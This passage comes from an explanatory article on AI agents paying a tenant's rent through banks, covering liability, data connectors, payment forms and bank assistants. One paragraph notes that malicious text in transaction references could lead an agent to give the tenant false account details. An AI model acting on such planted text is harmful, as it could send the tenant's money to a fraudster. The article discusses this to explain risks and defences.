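- **The bank required no code.** A payer who hasn't acted fraudulently bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank didn't require strong authentication. The tenant would still have to dispute that letting the agent click "Confirm" amounted to consent.
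- **The account number was wrong.** A bank that pays the account number it received has executed the order correctly. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but doesn't have to refund it.

In the last case, the bank has to refund the tenant if it failed to carry out the payee-name check and the money went to the wrong person as a result. If the bank displayed a warning and the agent clicked past it, the tenant can't claim a refund on that ground.

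European law also regulates payment initiation services, which are companies that start payments from a customer's account at another bank. They need a licence and must identify themselves to the bank. When such a payment is unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. This comes close to what the six banks propose, because the customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. These rules don't cover an AI company whose agent clicks through the bank's website as if it were the customer.

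### Reading data without moving money

JPMorgan and Citi block agents from logging in but still let customers share account data through connectors such as Plaid, which pass it from a bank to an app. Schwab is developing a similar connection based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. The protocol itself doesn't prevent payments, as IBTimes UK points out, so Schwab has to set permissions that block them.

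Through such a connection, the agent receives the balance as a labelled value instead of finding it on a page, so a redesign, a pop-up or a blurry digit no longer matters. The agent can still confuse the current balance with the available one, or work from data that is a few hours old. It also can't pay the rent this way, so the tenant has to enter the payment and can make mistakes too.

Malicious text in transaction references also remains a risk. It could lead the agent to give the tenant false account details, and the tenant might then send the money to that account themselves. The remaining defences are the payee-name check and a phone call to the landlord.

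Customers can withdraw this kind of access more easily than a shared password. In September, Chase began rolling out a page where customers can see which apps are connected, choose which accounts each app may read, limit how long its access lasts, and disconnect it. The legal basis for such connections is uncertain in the United States. The CFPB issued a rule in 2024 that required banks to provide them for free, but a federal court blocked the rule's enforcement. The CFPB is now reconsidering the rule, including whether banks may charge.

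### Paying through structured fields

An agent can also start a payment without operating the bank's website. GoCardless, a company that collects bank payments for businesses, offers a secure form that opens inside a chat with an AI assistant. The payer then approves a one-off payment in their banking app. The agent never needs the bank password, and the bank shows the payer the amount and the payee before money moves.

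This removes the missed clicks, the shifting buttons and the amount fields that fill from the right, but not mistakes that happen before the form opens. If the assistant misreads the landlord's invoice as €1,260.00 and that figure reaches the form, the banking app will show €1,260.00, and the tenant has to notice the error. The landlord would also have to collect rent through the service, which a private landlord with one flat probably doesn't do.

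A bank's own assistant could handle a transfer to anyone. The tenant would type the request, and the assistant would turn it into a structured message that a bank's programming interface accepts, with an identifier to prevent duplicates. The bank would then check the fields against the request and show the result in its app for approval.

| Failure | Read-only connection | Payment form in a chat | Bank's own assistant |
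|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's page changes | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The agent misreads a balance | Fewer misread digits, but it can still confuse two balances | Not affected | Fewer misread digits, but it can still confuse two balances |
| The agent misreads an invoice | Remains, if the tenant relies on the agent's figure | Remains | Remains |
| The agent picks the wrong saved payee | It can't pay anyone | The agent doesn't use the bank's payee list | Remains, but software can ask when two names match |
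| A retry pays twice | The agent can't pay | A second payment needs a second approval | Removed, if retries keep the same identifier |
| The tenant approves without reading | No agent payment to approve | Remains | Remains |

Using the bank's own assistant also changes who is responsible for mistakes. Citi's new terms on outside agents don't apply to its own AI tools, so customers who use Citi's tools take on no extra liability. In the United States, under Regulation E's commentary, a consumer isn't liable for mistaken transfers initiated by a bank's employee. An AI assistant isn't an employee, but a bank would have trouble arguing that a customer should pay because the bank's own software misread a request. However, customers can use only the assistant their bank provides, and the bank has little reason to let it recommend a better account elsewhere.

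Customers who want an outside agent to make payments can limit the damage by using a separate account. The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for agents that isolate the money, set limits and include a switch to stop the agent, but the customer still bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A tenant could do something similar by keeping €1,300.00 in an account with no overdraft and giving the agent access only to that account. A payment of €12,500.00 or a second payment of €1,250.00 would then fail, but a payment of €1,260.00 would still go through, and so would the full rent sent to the wrong person.
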